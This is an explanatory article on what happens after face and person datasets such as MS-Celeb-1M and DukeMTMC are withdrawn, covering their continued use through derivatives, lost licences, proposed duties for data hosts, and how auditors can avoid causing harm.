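MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC went offline in the first half of 2019, after investigations reported that the people in them had not consented and that companies with ties to mass surveillance were using them. Peng and colleagues traced later use in four steps:

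1. They searched papers for mentions of datasets and trained models derived from the three.
2. With the search engine Semantic Scholar, they collected papers that cited one of the originals or a derivative with at least 100 citations. This produced about 1,400 papers each for DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, and 7,732 for LFW.
3. They took 20% of each group, up to a limit of 400 papers, spread across the years of publication. The samples contained 946 different papers.
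4. One of the authors read the sampled papers and recorded which dataset or model each had used, if any.

In the samples, papers from 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. The samples covered 20% of papers, so the estimated totals are about 365 and 270 uses in the year after withdrawal. Only one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC involved the original, while 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images of people that was still available. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset, and 26 a model already trained on it.

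The true totals are probably higher, because the search missed some derivatives. But some of the 2020 papers may have been under review when the datasets went offline. The study also can't show how many researchers would have used the data if it had stayed online, so withdrawal may have had some effect.

Neither Microsoft nor the DukeMTMC team asked people to stop using the data when they withdrew it. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper and explained that the team had broken its ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without protections. Anyone who looked for DukeMTMC's website found only an error.

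Taking the websites down also removed the licences. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited sharing derived datasets, but someone with a copy of the dataset could no longer easily find those terms. Of 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three stated the non-commercial restriction.

Derived datasets can add harms that the original didn't have, and a review of the original items can't catch these. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, 21 of which enabled a new use that raises ethical questions. One adds masks to the faces in LFW, which helps programs recognise people who may have covered their faces on purpose. Seven add labels for characteristics such as gender, race or attractiveness.

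### Are people still using withdrawn data?

Nobody seems to have repeated the count, but recent papers still use MS-Celeb-1M, which was withdrawn over ethical concerns. *MSConv* (2025) trains a face-recognition model on MS1MV3, a cleaned version with 5.1 million images of 93,000 people, and describes it as widely used in recent years. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Neves, 2026) looks for quality defects in MS-Celeb-1M, such as duplicates and badly cropped faces, and measures how correcting them affects the models trained on it.

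Continued use can be careful. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses another cleaned version to test methods of hiding people's identities. The paper acknowledges that nobody in its source datasets gave individual consent. The team releases no images, limits access to researchers, and removes people on request.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. I think this is weak evidence of a decline, because the two teams searched differently. Peng and colleagues looked for particular kinds of trained model. The later team searched for the dataset's name, which could miss projects that use MS1MV3 and never mention MS-Celeb-1M.

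Even complete withdrawal would not have protected most of the people in MS-Celeb-1M. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared MS1MV3 with WebFace42M, another large collection of faces from the web, and flagged about 83,000 of the 93,000 people in MS1MV3 as also appearing in WebFace42M.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) concludes that researchers have little control over a dataset once they release it openly. Withdrawing a dataset is therefore most reliable before its release. Orr and Crawford interviewed a researcher whose earlier team had assembled satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. The team never released the images because it feared that an armed group could use them to find targets.

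### What the hosts of data could do

Dataset makers change jobs and let websites lapse, so some of these duties would suit the sites that host the files. Longjohn and colleagues set out most of the following, and Peng and colleagues add the last:

- **Checks at submission.** The host would do at least a basic ethical check. It could recruit volunteer experts, as some journals recruit editors.
- **A named maintainer.** Someone, preferably one of the makers, would agree to answer questions and deal with faults.
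- **A channel for reports.** Users would report problems in one place, where other users could see them.
- **Visible notices.** A withdrawn dataset's page would stay up, with its original description, the reason for withdrawal, and instructions to people who have copies. In a case study of six withdrawn datasets, three had gone offline without any stated reason.
- **Persistent version numbers.** Any change to a file would produce a new number. The Iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements, circulated for years in several versions with different values, so published results on it aren't necessarily comparable.
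- **Notice to derived datasets.** The warning would appear wherever the data or its derivatives remain available.

The last duty, notifying the maintainers of derived datasets, is the hardest. The maintainers of LFW and DukeMTMC kept lists of derivatives, but Peng and colleagues found the lists far from complete. None of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 papers linked to the data they used. If every derived dataset had to include its parent's identifier, a host could find the derived datasets automatically and write to their maintainers.

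A notice about a problem is easily lost, as happens with retracted scientific papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a dataset of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the dataset mentions the retraction.

Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected wording of passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or a correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The test was easy, and it doesn't show how labels in training data would affect a model. An AI model also did nearly all the checking for the study. But it makes sense to attach a warning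 to the item itself, because people who copy a dataset don't usually copy its web page.

Many datasets are on sites that can't do any of this. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023.

| Where the authors put the data | Papers |
|---|---|
| Personal or laboratory website | 44 |
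| Zenodo | 34 |
| GitHub | 33 |
| Google Drive | 32 |
| Hugging Face | 20 |

Zenodo gives each dataset a permanent identifier and a place for version information, which personal websites and cloud drives generally lack. More than half of the papers (57%) drew on existing datasets or other outside sources, often without enough detail to trace them, so the maker of a withdrawn source might not know whom to tell. Wu and colleagues found no licence for the data in 36 papers, and only 20 papers had authors who manually approved each access request. These figures predate the conference's requirement for machine-readable descriptions, so practice may have improved.

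Someone has to do this work, but dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalues what they do and that lasting duties could discourage them further. Longjohn and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what would persuade hosts to enforce such rules. Conferences have more leverage, since they can require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV now caution against using retracted data. These cautions are weaker than a requirement, and they won't cover derivatives of retracted datasets unless they mention them explicitly.

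### How auditors can avoid doing harm

An audit can create new copies of the material it is meant to remove. An auditor who downloads a large web dataset may end up storing illegal images, and *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that simply downloading some datasets can create legal liability. For images of child abuse, the auditor should use hash matching and leave any matches to an organisation with the authority to examine them. If private material is legal to hold, the auditor should keep it on a machine with few users and set a date for deleting it.

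A second concern is the effect on the people who read the items. Larson and Leach used a small team instead of crowdworkers, which protects privacy but exposes each member to more of the worst material. That was tolerable for employment forms but would be a serious problem for violent images.

Publishing the findings is also risky, because a detailed report can lead readers to the worst items. Prabhu and Birhane omitted from their paper the details of how they had identified people in ImageNet, and emailed one example privately to the dataset's curator. Larson and Leach hid the private details in their example pages and demonstrated their replacement method on ordinary dates from business documents instead of anyone's date of birth.

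Withholding evidence makes an audit harder for others to check. Auditors can give the full evidence to a second group that agrees to keep it confidential, then publish that group's verdict. They should also tell the dataset's maker about the problem before publishing and set a deadline, as security researchers do with software flaws. This gives the maker time to take the files down before the report leads people to them.

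### Does deleting data make research harder to check?

If a dataset disappears, other researchers can't repeat the experiments that used it. Peng and colleagues quote a related concern from Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen that people need to be able to study a dataset if everyday systems were built on it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. Companies may also hold private datasets with the same faults, which outsiders can't audit.

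But there are options between leaving a dataset public and destroying it. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that a retired benchmark remain available to approved people for purposes such as legal investigations or research on benchmarks. Most experiments don't need the harmful part of the data. Replacing the private details in RVL-CDIP had almost no effect on classification, so Larson and Leach conclude that there is no research reason to prefer the original pages. For illegal images, researchers can keep the counts and documentation and leave the images to the authorities.

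Taking the files down achieves little on its own, because researchers who ignore the withdrawal can often find a copy. Those who respect it lose the data, and an archive with controlled access would at least let them check old results.
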